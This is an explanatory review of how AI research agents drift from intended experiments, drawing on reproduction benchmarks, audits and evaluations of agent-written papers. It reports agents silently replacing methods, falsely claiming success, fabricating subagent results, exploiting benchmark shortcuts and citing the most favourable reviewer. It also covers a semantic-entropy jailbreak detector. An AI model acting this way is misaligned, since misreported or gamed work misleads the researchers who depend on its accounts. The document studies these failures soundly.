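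The model also fell back on familiar defaults despite instructions. When told to search for the most recent version of the Hanabi software, it skipped the search and installed an old version. It later misattributed unrelated errors to the correct library and went back to the outdated one. Trehan and Chopra trace such defaults to training data, which is plausible for an old package that appears in many examples. The explanation is less convincing for the PyTorch rewrite, because the agent may have been following the request for modern practices.

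Agents also lost track of earlier decisions. The coding agent made up settings instead of looking them up in the plan. While drafting the paper, it relied on recent results and did not consult the earliest idea and hypothesis files, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. An agent that does not reread the original question would struggle to report that it had answered a different one, though the researchers did not observe this directly.

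Trehan and Chopra traced some of the false reports of success to evaluations that relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. They also suspect that training models to please human raters makes them too optimistic, but they did not test this.

The evidence comes from four ideas with one or two runs each. The researchers identified the failures by reading the records and did not measure how often they occurred. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle long training runs better.

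### The accepted paper and its substitutes

The jailbreak project needed no model training. The agents only had to sample answers from existing models and compute statistics. In their shorter account of the project, Trehan and Chopra attribute its success to this simplicity. They had chosen the idea more for its feasibility than its novelty.

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a model ignore its safety training. The agents expected such prompts to create a conflict inside the model and therefore inconsistent answers. They measured the inconsistency with semantic entropy. The method samples several answers to one prompt, groups those with the same meaning and computes

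*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose a model gives two refusals, two compliant answers and one evasive answer. Then *H* is about 1.05, which suggests an attack. If all five answers are the same refusal, *H* is 0 and the prompt looks harmless. The paper reports that the detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, mostly because well-trained models refused in such consistent language.

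Farquhar and colleagues' original version of semantic entropy groups two answers together if each implies the other. The agents instead grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. One AI reviewer listed this difference among the paper's weaknesses.

This was not silent drift, because the original idea file already specified clustered embeddings. The abstract also calls the method an "embedding-based implementation" adapted from that of Farquhar and colleagues, and limits the conclusion to "this SE variant", so readers can see the substitution. They still need to decide how far the result applies. Identical refusals would form one group under either method, so the main failure probably affects both. The paper also found that results depended heavily on settings such as the similarity cut-off, a problem that may be specific to the embedding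 version.

The title, "Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection", makes a bolder claim. The agents planned to test the effect of stronger alignment by comparing Qwen2.5-72B with smaller models. Model size is a weak proxy for alignment because larger models also differ in general ability. The abstract attributes more predictable outputs to stronger alignment without mentioning size. Trehan and Chopra list weaknesses from the four reviews, but none concerns this proxy, which matters more to the title's claim than the choice of embeddings does.

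The planned test of the explanation was also loose. A missed jailbreak counted as a case of consistent refusal if its answers had a duplicate rate above 0.6 and formed at most two groups. But a missed jailbreak has low entropy by definition, so a small number of groups is unsurprising. As written, the criterion also did not require the repeated answers to be refusals.

The project's question changed after the first results. The agents initially predicted that semantic entropy would beat a simpler consistency measure by at least 0.1 in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. When the detector failed, the revision agent turned the project into a study of the failure. The new first hypothesis was that semantic entropy would lose to simple baselines on the same benchmark, where the agents had already seen it fail. The abstract discloses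 that the original expectation failed, but not that the agents wrote the later hypotheses after seeing that failure.

People were partly responsible for what the paper disclosed. The agents' early drafts emphasised the positive results and played down the limitations. People had to identify degenerate outputs, temper the claims and make sure the limitations section reported the statistical problems.

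Acceptance was also a limited check. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three language models reviewed 253 complete submissions, a human expert read each of the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. On a six-point scale, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23, so a paper's score depended heavily on the reviewer. The models gave the jailbreak paper 4, 6 and 4, the human expert gave it a 4, and it passed a code audit. The model that gave it a 6 identified no significant weaknesses.

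### Energy efficiency judged by prediction accuracy

In an older case, the unsuitable metric was already in the starting code. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. They ran it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and asked for research on recommender systems with a smaller carbon footprint. Because the system needed working code to start from, they also supplied a program that predicted film ratings and measured RMSE, the typical size of its prediction errors.

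Seven of the twelve ideas ran and led to manuscripts. One manuscript claimed an energy-efficient algorithm based on a better RMSE and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, neither of which measures energy. The one-second improvement could easily be noise, and memory use went up. The manuscript did not discuss the significance of the improvement or the extra memory, or explain why a method designed to save energy should predict ratings better. A careful reader could have rejected the claim from the reported numbers. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed the serious flaws that Beel and colleagues found.

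A student replication produced a similar mismatch. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan (2025) asked the system to "optimize energy efficiency" and gave it code for the same kind of recommender. According to Papoyan's summaries, two of the five resulting papers, one on the efficiency of different batch sizes and one on better starting values, based their main results on prediction accuracy.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the original case "objective drift" and attributes it to the system's inability to retain its computing constraint. It also describes the experiment differently. In its version, the agent tested a new schedule for training neural networks and compute use rose, but in the original evaluation the program was a simple recommender and its training time fell slightly. Because the supplied code already measured accuracy, the system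 may have just kept the metric it was given.

These tests were of an early version of the system, so they are weak evidence about current agents. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the AI Scientist, appeared in Nature more than a year after the evaluation by Beel and colleagues.

### Remedies without a controlled test

Trehan and Chopra adjusted their procedure as problems appeared. They separated writing code from running it so that agents could test the code first. They planned several hypotheses per project, put settings in a shared file and had the coding agent log its decisions after each session. They also recommend checking every stage against raw data instead of an agent's summary.

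They did not test whether any of this works. They did not systematically compare versions, so they cannot tell which changes contributed to the one success, which was also the easiest idea to run. They plan controlled experiments on hundreds of ideas.

Some remedies fell short in these attempts. The coding agent still reverted to old library versions after receiving explicit instructions and current documentation. Session logs helped it remember decisions but added to the growing number of files it had to manage. The evaluation agent found the central problems in both world-model attempts, but in the jailbreak project a person had to point out the degenerate output.

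One of Trehan and Chopra's recommendations could encourage drift. They advise leaving datasets and metrics out of early planning because such details led models towards outdated methods. This may help with software libraries, but it postpones the choice of measure until just before the experiment runs, when agents are under the most pressure to simplify. They also advise specifying many small decisions in advance. A plan can follow both recommendations if it specifies what the experiment must test and leaves the software versions for later. For the tree search, it could have included the instruction "If the search is too slow, stop and report this instead of replacing it." An agent that ignores instructions about libraries might ignore this one too, but an auditor would still have a clear rule to check.

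## Reproduction benchmarks, where the intended method is written down

When an agent reproduces a published paper, an auditor knows in advance what the experiment should be, because the paper specifies the method, data and metric and reports a result to compare with. This makes departures easiest to count in reproduction. But the agent doesn't have to choose a measure, which is the step that went wrong in the trivia example, so an agent that reproduces papers faithfully might still pick a poor measure for a loosely worded idea.

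Even a published paper leaves gaps in its description of the method. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) supplements each paper with clarifications from its original authors. Without these, an agent that filled a gap differently from the authors could appear to have departed from the method.

### What each scoring rule would catch

In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. The agent submits its own code with a script that should regenerate the results, and the testers run the script on a fresh machine. A language model then grades the submission against a rubric, a tree of requirements developed with one of the paper's authors. The model marks each of the 8,316 requirements at the ends of the branches as pass or fail, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Some requirements concern whether the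 code implements a method correctly, some whether it ran, and some whether the output matches the paper's findings.

A judge checking the code requirements should catch a replaced method, but partial credit can make the swap look minor. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to three contributions, each with one requirement for code, one for execution and one for results. An agent replaces one method with a simpler one that produces the expected trend. If the judge fails only that method's code requirement, the agent scores 8/9, or 89%. An agent that implemented everything faithfully but missed one result would get the same score.

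The judge can also miss the swap because it reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant and isn't given the source code when it grades results. On submissions that people had also graded, its F1 score was 0.83, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code requirements and doesn't run the code, so it can't show whether the agent's experiment works or produces the paper's results.

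*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a paper's original code and data. It has 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy. To pass, it must answer every question correctly. For numbers that vary between runs, the answer must fall within a 95% prediction interval based on three manual runs. The grader does not check how the agent reached the answer.

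*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' logs and found that 20 of the 45 hardest test tasks allowed shortcuts. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default colours. In another, the agent could count rows in an existing file without reproducing anything. Nadgir and colleagues removed or edited such tasks. They still accept runs where the agent reproduces only the part it needs, or writes its own script to avoid running all of the paper's code, as long as the final computation is correct.

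In their logs, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they made a targeted fix to the original code, compared with 67.8% when they abandoned the code and rewrote it. Checking the answer therefore flagged about a third of the rewrites. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 could not load a Java package, switched to a simplified calculation that skipped the preprocessing, and got the wrong value. The other two thirds produced accepted answers, but the grade alone does not show whether those rewrites followed the original method.

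A strict answer key can also penalise good work. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 announcement, the automatic grader rejected some answers that Opus reached by a correct but slightly different technique.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the experiment to the agent. The agent receives a research question, a high-level description of the method and a repository with key files hidden. It must then choose the experimental variables, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A model judge scores the design, implementation and conclusion separately against the original study. Another program tests whether the code runs, and a monitor searches the logs for fake or hard-coded data. Of the four benchmarks, *EXP-Bench* comes closest to testing for drift, because an agent can lose marks for planning the wrong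 experiment even if its code works.

EXP-Bench also reports how often agents meet all its criteria at once. In the tasks for which Kon and colleagues ran the code, the average score was 20.6% with the log monitor alone. It fell to 3.7% when they also required a correct design and conclusion, to 0.4% when they added a correct implementation, and to 0.2% when they added working code. Some agents had written plausible answers without running the experiment, and they get no credit under the combined criteria. However, an agent with a sound but different design may also fail.

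Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, introduced AutoExperiment, which removes one or more functions from a paper's code. The agent must write them again, run the given commands and report the results. It passes if every result *x* is within 5% of the original code's result *x*\*:

|*x* − *x*\*| / |*x*\*| ≤ 0.05

This catches any substitution that moves a result far enough. But if the original method reaches 90% accuracy and a simpler one reaches 87%, the simpler one passes because the relative difference is only 3.3%. Tasks have about six or more test results on average, which makes it less likely that a substituted method passes by coincidence. Kim and colleagues also shortened some training runs to save time. Unlike an agent that quietly cuts its training steps, they disclosed this and checked that the short tests still separated correct solutions from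 incorrect ones.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Departure it should catch | Departure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Code, execution and results, with partial credit | A missing or replaced component | A swap in a file the judge does not read |
| CORE-Bench | Answers about the output | A shortcut that gives a wrong answer | A different procedure that gives the right answer |
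| EXP-Bench | Design, code, execution and conclusion | A plan that varies the wrong thing | A swap the model judge overlooks |
| AutoExperiment | Every result within 5% | A rewritten function that changes the results | A simpler function with similar results |

None of these scores distinguishes a disclosed departure from a silent one. An agent that reports "I used half the data because training was too slow" and an agent that hides the same change could get the same score.

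### Scores in late 2026

The scores reported when these benchmarks launched are now out of date. The best agent on the hardest level of CORE-Bench scored 21% in 2024, and the best on PaperBench scored 21.0% in 2025. On EXP-Bench, the best agent completed 0.5% of experiments with everything correct and working. On AutoExperiment, the best pass rate was 36.5% with one function missing and 9.6% with two.

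The best agents score near the maximum on CORE-Bench. On the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Opus 4.5 scored 78%, which rose to 95.5% after people corrected the grading. Nadgir and colleagues then built a cleaned-up version with 39 tasks, on which the top agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the original tasks came from a platform whose projects were already known to be reproducible, so the scores may not carry over to messier repositories.

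Agents still struggle with broader reproduction tasks. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), an October benchmark of 93 tasks from several disciplines, GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average partial score, 59.1%, but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It scored 72.7% on modelling but 52.8% on validation. In March, the best agent in *PRBench* (2026) scored 34% on reproducing physics papers, and no agent completed a reproduction from start to finish. These agents understood the methods moderately well but consistently failed to reproduce the data accurately.

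An agent that scores 59% may have lost the other 41% because it ran out of time, made mistakes or replaced a hard step with an easy one. Someone has to examine the individual runs to tell these causes apart.

### Five kinds of failure in 30 runs

In *Beyond Execution* (August 2026), Yu, Xu and colleagues used their system, ABE-Ralph, to carry out and audit 30 reproductions of well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning. They use "methodological hallucination" to mean a silent violation of the planned experiment that doesn't stop the code from running. The audit found 13 runs clean and sorted the failures in the other 17 into five types. A run could have more than one type of failure.

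| Failure type | Runs | Example | Does it change what is tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method replaced | 5 | An exact string lookup stood in for a text generator | Yes, when the method really was replaced |
| Protocol silently changed | 6 | A summarisation model trained from scratch after its pretrained weights failed to download | Usually |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | Older image networks beat the Vision Transformer in a small run without pretraining | Yes, if the report treats the run as a test of the original claim |
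| Wrong labels in the output file | 2 | The file said "acc" instead of "accuracy" | No, this is formatting |
| Incomplete execution | 16 | The agent never evaluated a long-document model on its main dataset | Usually not, this is missing work |

The paper on PEGASUS, a summarisation model, is about the value of a particular kind of pretraining. The agent skipped the pretrained weights and trained the model for three passes over 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then did 32% worse than BERT and 55% worse than BART, two other language models, which reversed the paper's ranking. Because the model had not received any pretraining, this run could not show whether the pretraining works.

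Scale caused a similar problem for the Vision Transformer, an image classifier that needs pretraining on a large amount of data to outperform conventional networks. Without that pretraining, its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and conventional networks beat it. This result may be a valid finding about small datasets, but it is misleading when reported as evidence against the original claim.

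Incomplete execution, the most common type, is weak evidence of drift. If an agent evaluates only one dataset out of three, a reader who knows this can still use the one result. Yu and colleagues' main definition requires the agent to claim full validation despite stopping early, which would be misleading, but their appendix drops that condition and describes evaluations that ended early because of computing limits.

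Going by the individual labels, 12 of the 30 runs had at least one of the three types that can change what is tested. The other five flagged runs had only missing work or a naming problem. The case descriptions narrow the 12 further. Six look like clear substitutions:

- For BERT, the agent chose different language tasks, such as sentiment analysis, from the ones it was supposed to reproduce.
- For SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images, it settled for beating chance instead of beating earlier methods.
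- For ColBERT, a search model, it left out the difficult wrong answers that the model needs in training.
- For PEGASUS and the Vision Transformer, it skipped the pretraining.
- For PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, all nine runs on simulated robots crashed. The report claimed success at this kind of continuous control on the basis of CartPole, a simple balancing task with discrete actions.

The remaining six are harder to classify. In two, Yu and colleagues describe incorrect or non-standard settings, which could be ordinary mistakes. For DDIM, an image generator, the agent never ran the slower method it is supposed to beat, so it did not test the speed claim. In the Improved DDPM run, another image generator, unstable training removed the expected gain. For U-Net, which outlines structures in medical images, a shallow version beat the full version on limited data.

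The string lookup is also less certain than the main text suggests, because the appendix describes a different failure. The run was meant to test retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model finds relevant documents and uses them to write an answer. According to the main text, the generator failed to compile and the agent replaced it with a lookup. In the appendix, the generator kept working and answered from memory when the search failed. It got 1.8% of those answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when the search succeeded. In both accounts, the experiment did not properly test retrieval-augmented generation.

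### The contracts and the three checks

Before a run begins, ABE-Ralph records the intended experiment in a structured file, which Yu and colleagues call a contract. The file lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, method and metrics, along with the computing budget and the conditions for success and failure. The published example covers DPR, a method that finds documents by comparing numerical representations of text. Its target is for the correct passage to appear among the top 20 results for 78% of questions, with an accepted range of 73% to 80%. DPR must also beat BM25, an older keyword method, on every main metric.

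A contract can also limit how an agent responds to a fault. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64. The smaller images would make the task different, whereas smaller batches mostly make it slower. (General methods for approving and enforcing such contracts are a separate matter.)

After the run, the design calls for three checks, and a run must pass all of them:

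1. The number check asks whether the new method beats its baseline in the same direction as in the paper, and whether its result is close enough to the published one.
2. The logic check asks whether the code, logs and results fit the paper's claims and the planned procedure.
3. The code-structure check compares the program's structure with the original algorithm and looks for required components.

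Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy for its method and 70% for the baseline, and the contract allows a relative error of 5%. A reproduction that gets 78% and 71% passes the number check, because the method still beats the baseline and 78 is 2.5% below 80. If the baseline instead gets 79%, the reproduction fails, even though the method still scores 78%. A lookup that happens to score 78% can also pass the number check, so the design needs the other two checks.

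The appendix describes simpler versions of all three checks. Its number check only confirms that the output file contains entries for the expected datasets and method. It does not compare any values, and its outcome does not affect the final decision. The logic check gives Claude the paper's claims and the agent's report, and asks it to act as a senior reviewer. If Claude sees nothing else, it will struggle to notice a change that the report leaves out.

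The code-structure check in the appendix searches the main program for the names of required components. A component can be present but do nothing, like the disconnected training signal in Trehan and Chopra's SALVO project. The example contract for DPR lists no required components, so there would have been no names to search for.

### What the ablation measured

Yu and colleagues tested the three checks by removing them one at a time (ablation). The full system scored 44.2 on average.

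| Part removed | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Logic check | −5.5 |
| Code-structure check | −1.6 |
| Number check | −0.7 |

They conclude that the logic check matters most and that numbers alone are a weak safeguard. The second conclusion is plausible, since a replaced method can produce a believable number, but the ablation is poor evidence for it. If the number check works as the appendix describes, it compares no values and does not affect the decision, so removing it should hardly change the results.

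According to the appendix, the researchers also removed instructions from the agent's prompts when they switched off checks. Without the logic check, the agent was no longer told to audit its work in depth and look for root causes. Without the code-structure check, it also skipped the search for reference code. Either change could make the reproduction itself worse, regardless of what the auditor catches afterwards.

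The outcome was also a general quality score, not a count of detected substitutions. According to the appendix, the score is 20% design, 25% reliability, 25% rigour and 30% completeness, so a drop of 5.5 points could mean that the agent finished less of the work. To compare how well the checks detect substitutions, researchers would need to plant known ones in finished runs and count how many each check finds.

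### Whose runs, whose labels and what the reports disclosed

All 30 runs came from ABE-Ralph, whose agent had a contract and instructions to follow it. The failure rates therefore describe a supervised agent working under a tight budget, which in the DPR example was 18 hours on a laptop graphics card. Agents might depart from the paper more often without a contract and less often with more computing power.

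Yu and colleagues compared ABE-Ralph with other systems whose prompts contained equivalent instructions. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 overall and 90 for alignment with the reference method, while Claude Code scored 51.0 and 78. They write that Claude Code often took shortcuts, such as lowering image resolution, but they do not give its failure rates by type. The comparison suggests that the framework as a whole helps, but it does not show how much the framework reduces drift.

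A program labeled the failures by searching the verification results for phrases such as "substituted", "from scratch" and "time budget" and assigning a failure type to each match. This method is crude because training from scratch violates the plan for PEGASUS but is the correct procedure for many other models. Claude both carried out the reproductions and reviewed them, so it may have overlooked the same problems in both roles. Yu and colleagues do not report checking the labels against human judgments.

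The paper is also inconsistent in places. The main text uses DPR as its example of wrong labels in the output file, but the appendix lists DPR as clean. For DDIM, the agent completed one of three planned configurations in one account and four of twelve conditions in the other. These discrepancies might not change the totals much, but most categories have only two to six runs, so a few corrections would matter. Six clear substitutions in 30 runs is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 37% even if the runs were a random sample.

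It is also unclear which changes the contracts allowed. The DPR contract permits a smaller model, smaller batches and fewer passes over the data, yet Yu and colleagues give reduced batch sizes and fewer training passes as examples of silent protocol changes. An agent that makes a permitted reduction has not broken the contract, although it should still report the reduced scale.

The biggest gap is that Yu and colleagues do not record, for each run, whether the agent's final report mentioned the protocol change. They define these failures as silent and write that agents did not register protocol changes in their final reports. But if the reviewer learned from the report that the agent had trained PEGASUS from scratch, a human reader could have learned it there too. The PPO run is the only case they describe as a false claim in the report. To find out whether the changes in the other flagged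 runs were silent, someone would have to read each report and note whether it states the change next to the results.

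## Two unpublished research questions, and what agents did with critical reviews

A test that gives an agent only a research question, and has the people who posed it judge the answer, is harder than a reproduction benchmark, which also gives the agent a method to follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran such a test, which they call a shadow evaluation, on the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The graders had spent months on the same questions.

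Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented GPUs and web access. Each could also get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent, a separate model session that was given only the finished PDF and the conference's review form.

The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by how the agents handled hundreds of hours of computing, and they found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ones. The agents went wrong later, when they turned their hypotheses into experiments and claims.

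### Five traits in place of a structure

The first question was whether a language model's personas (stable patterns of behaviour) can be broken down and controlled as positions in a "trait space" by changing its weights. The researchers asked for a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent or can be combined, and a test on a behaviour the agent had not trained for.

The agent fine-tuned a model towards one trait at a time and subtracted the original weights *w*₀ from the new weights *wₜ*, which gives a direction *dₜ* = *wₜ* − *w*₀ for each trait *t*. It compared directions by their cosine similarity:

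cos(*dₛ*, *dₜ*) = *dₛ* · *dₜ* / (|*dₛ*| |*dₜ*|)

This is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The agent reported that repeated runs of one trait were more alike than runs of different traits.

It used five main traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, saw no principled reason for these five and wrote that the results did not extend when the agent went to ten. Five traits give ten pairs to compare. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps personas through a model's internal activations, starts from 240 traits, enough for 28,680 pairs. Five traits picked because they differ, rather than at random, give little evidence of how much traits overlap in general.

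The agent also measured something easier than the question asked about. It mainly scored a trait by the share of generated words that appeared on that trait's word list. Africa called this potentially circular, because the agent had fine-tuned the model on text typical of the trait. For example, a model trained on letters full of "hereby" and "pursuant" will use those words more often, so its formality score will rise even if its writing is otherwise as chatty as before.

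For the last part of the question, the agent looked for harmful behaviour that it had not trained for and found none. Africa thought this was largely due to the small training sets, since such behaviour is hard to produce even under good conditions.

The agent had planned to try three methods over 42 hours of exploration. It settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results.

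### Six statistics in place of everything inside the model

The second question was about prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions about tables of data. The network reads labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with no further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the unlabelled rows differ from the labelled ones. The researchers wanted a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes in the data. The agent could use the network's activations and gradients, and the brief required a contribution that depends on properties specific to these networks.

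The agent tried signals such as the network's attention to its labelled rows. It rejected all its approaches within 14 hours and never resumed the search for a new one. Its paper concluded that a detector gains nothing from using the network's internal signals. The paper instead offered a test that uses only the network's predictions, which is close to the opposite of what the brief requested. The test reached an AUROC of 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

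One of the paper's two negative claims does hold in general, and showing this needs no experiment. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A detector that receives only unlabelled inputs will therefore raise the alarm equally often with and without the shift, whatever it computes from them.

No such argument supports the other claim, about shifts in the inputs themselves. The experiments suggest that a detector built on any of six hand-designed statistics of the network's internals does no better than the best detector that uses only predictions. But the claim covers every statistic that could be computed from those internals, so a single exception would refute it.

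Six failures would be weak evidence even if the agent had picked the six statistics at random, which it did not. If a share *p* of all statistics worked, six random draws would all fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁶. This probability is 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.39, so more than a third of the statistics could work and six random draws would still all fail about 5% of the time. Signals that fail individually may also work in combination.

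Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". Nguyen also wrote, from experience in the field, that these signals do not work, so the narrow result is probably right. The paper would have been sound on this point if it had claimed only the narrow result.

Lack of resources does not explain the narrowing well, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In Trehan and Chopra's tree-search attempt, by contrast, the agent simplified under a time limit. Kirgis and colleagues suggest another pressure on the agents here, which had to hand in a paper and had no option to give up. This may have made a negative result the natural way to finish.

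### The AI reviewers had raised the same objections

The agents received good criticism. The table compares the human experts' objections with those in each agent's last review by its own subagent.

| Paper | Human expert | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five traits look hand-picked | The agent chose nearly independent traits, "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The word-list measure may be circular | A fixed word list may pick up topic instead of verbosity |
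| Personas | The training sets are small and poorly justified | Training on a harmless tone and then finding no harmful acts is true almost by definition |
| Shift detector | A few failed signals do not show that none can work | Six failed statistics do not rule out an advantage |
| Shift detector | The agent rewrote a rival method whose code was public | Beating one's own rewrite is weaker than beating the released code |

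This overlap also partly addresses the worry that the human reviewers' grading was biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of the original one. But the AI reviewer objected to the same choices without having seen any original paper.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to objections about the design by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they sometimes ran new experiments. After a score of 3 out of 10, the persona agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had demanded. It later gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. It also spent part of its last day on a new method, which failed. Despite these changes, it kept the five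 traits at the centre of the paper.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute much of this to how the agents weighed the comments. The AI reviews included the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. For example, if one of a review's twelve comments is that the agent picked its traits by hand, an agent could fix the other eleven and still have no better evidence for its main claim.

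A larger experiment shows a similar split. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised 30 conference papers, 25 of them rejected, in response to reviews. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea, so the combined rate of 77% mostly reflects execution. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's rules, which required the agent to keep each paper's central contribution and record any objection that would change it as unresolved. The weaknesses in the idea also mostly concerned novelty and importance, not whether the paper measured the right thing.

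The same experiment is good evidence that reviews can help. Papers improved more when the agent received a fresh AI review each round than when it reread a fixed self-review prompt, and an outside AI reviewer also scored the later versions higher. Agents can evidently add a missing baseline or rerun a weak experiment when asked, but the shadow evaluation suggests they do much worse when answering an objection requires a different design.

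### The pull of the most lenient reviewer

The agents also handled disagreement between reviewers badly. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, but the other tools and the subagents were much less favourable. Both agents gave the favourable recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. One agent never used its prepaid review from refine.ink, which Kirgis and colleagues considered the strongest tool available.

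If an agent goes by its most favourable review, each reviewer it adds makes an unsound paper more likely to pass. If three reviewers each approve an unsound paper 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will approve it 66% of the time. Reviewers built on similar models probably make similar mistakes, which would lower this figure, but not below 30%.

Both papers in the shadow evaluation deserved rejection, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The evaluation therefore can't show that agents should simply obey the harshest reviewer, which would require testing reviewers on good papers as well as bad ones.

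*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on research proposals. It took 1,099 submissions to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and reduced each to its hypothesis and planned experiments, with the results removed. The human reviewers' soundness scores served as labels. Twelve language models then judged whether each plan could adequately test its hypothesis, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict prompt that told them to assume low soundness unless the proposal was clearly strong.

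The first two columns of figures are averages over the twelve models. The last two are calculated from those averages for a set of proposals in which half are sound.

| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal is sound | Chance that a rejected proposal is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 55% | 76% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 65% | 56% |

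With the ordinary prompt, an approval is almost uninformative, while a rejection is fairly good evidence that the proposal is unsound. The agents in the shadow evaluation acted as if approvals were the more informative verdict, though the comparison is loose because their reviews came from other tools and covered finished papers. The strict prompt mostly replaces wrong approvals with wrong rejections. Under it, GPT-5.4 went from a fairly balanced reviewer to one that rejected every proposal, which made its verdicts uninformative. The same prompt improved Claude Opus 4.6, which rejected 72% of the unsound proposals and approved 66% of the sound ones.

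The labels are imperfect because the original reviewers had seen the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher judging each proposal. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers called unsound.

Training to please human raters does not seem to be the main reason models rejected so few unsound proposals, though Trehan and Chopra suspected it of making models too optimistic. Qwen3.5 rejected 19.0% of these proposals without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and 19.2% with it. The comparison covered only one model family, so others may differ.

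In one experiment, *SoundnessBench* took 100 sound proposals and kept each hypothesis but replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from a different field. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so the model can notice that an experiment does not match its hypothesis, at least when the mismatch is glaring. The swaps that matter in practice are subtler. Trivia questions are a much closer match for a hypothesis about honesty than a medical imaging dataset would be.

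When flaws occurred naturally, the models sometimes noticed them and approved the plan anyway. GPT-5.4 pointed out that a proposal for more efficient speech processing included no measurements of efficiency, but still rated it highly. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might already cover them implicitly. This is nearly the same mistake as in the recommender study by Beel and colleagues, where a system claimed energy savings based on prediction accuracy. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to familiar benchmarks and thorough comparisons than to the gap, though they base this on a few examples.

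### How much the agents disclosed

By the definition used here, most of the narrowing in the shadow evaluation was not silent drift. Kirgis and colleagues examined the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more attractive claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. Both human reviewers marked the limitations as adequately addressed, and Nguyen praised the paper's honesty.

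A reader could therefore learn that the evidence came from five traits or six statistics. The second paper still listed its general negative claim among its main contributions. Africa found the first paper so heavily qualified that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. Nguyen noticed that the second paper's main text and an appendix gave different rules for raising the alarm, so it was unclear which detector had produced a table of results. This may be a simple error, but a reader of the table could not have known what the experiment tested.

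Some collaborators on the team argued that the early retreat to a negative result resembled reward hacking, meaning getting credit without doing the intended task. Kirgis and colleagues reserved the term for a paper that misleads its reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. By that definition, no reward hacking occurred, because the subagents kept rejecting the drafts.

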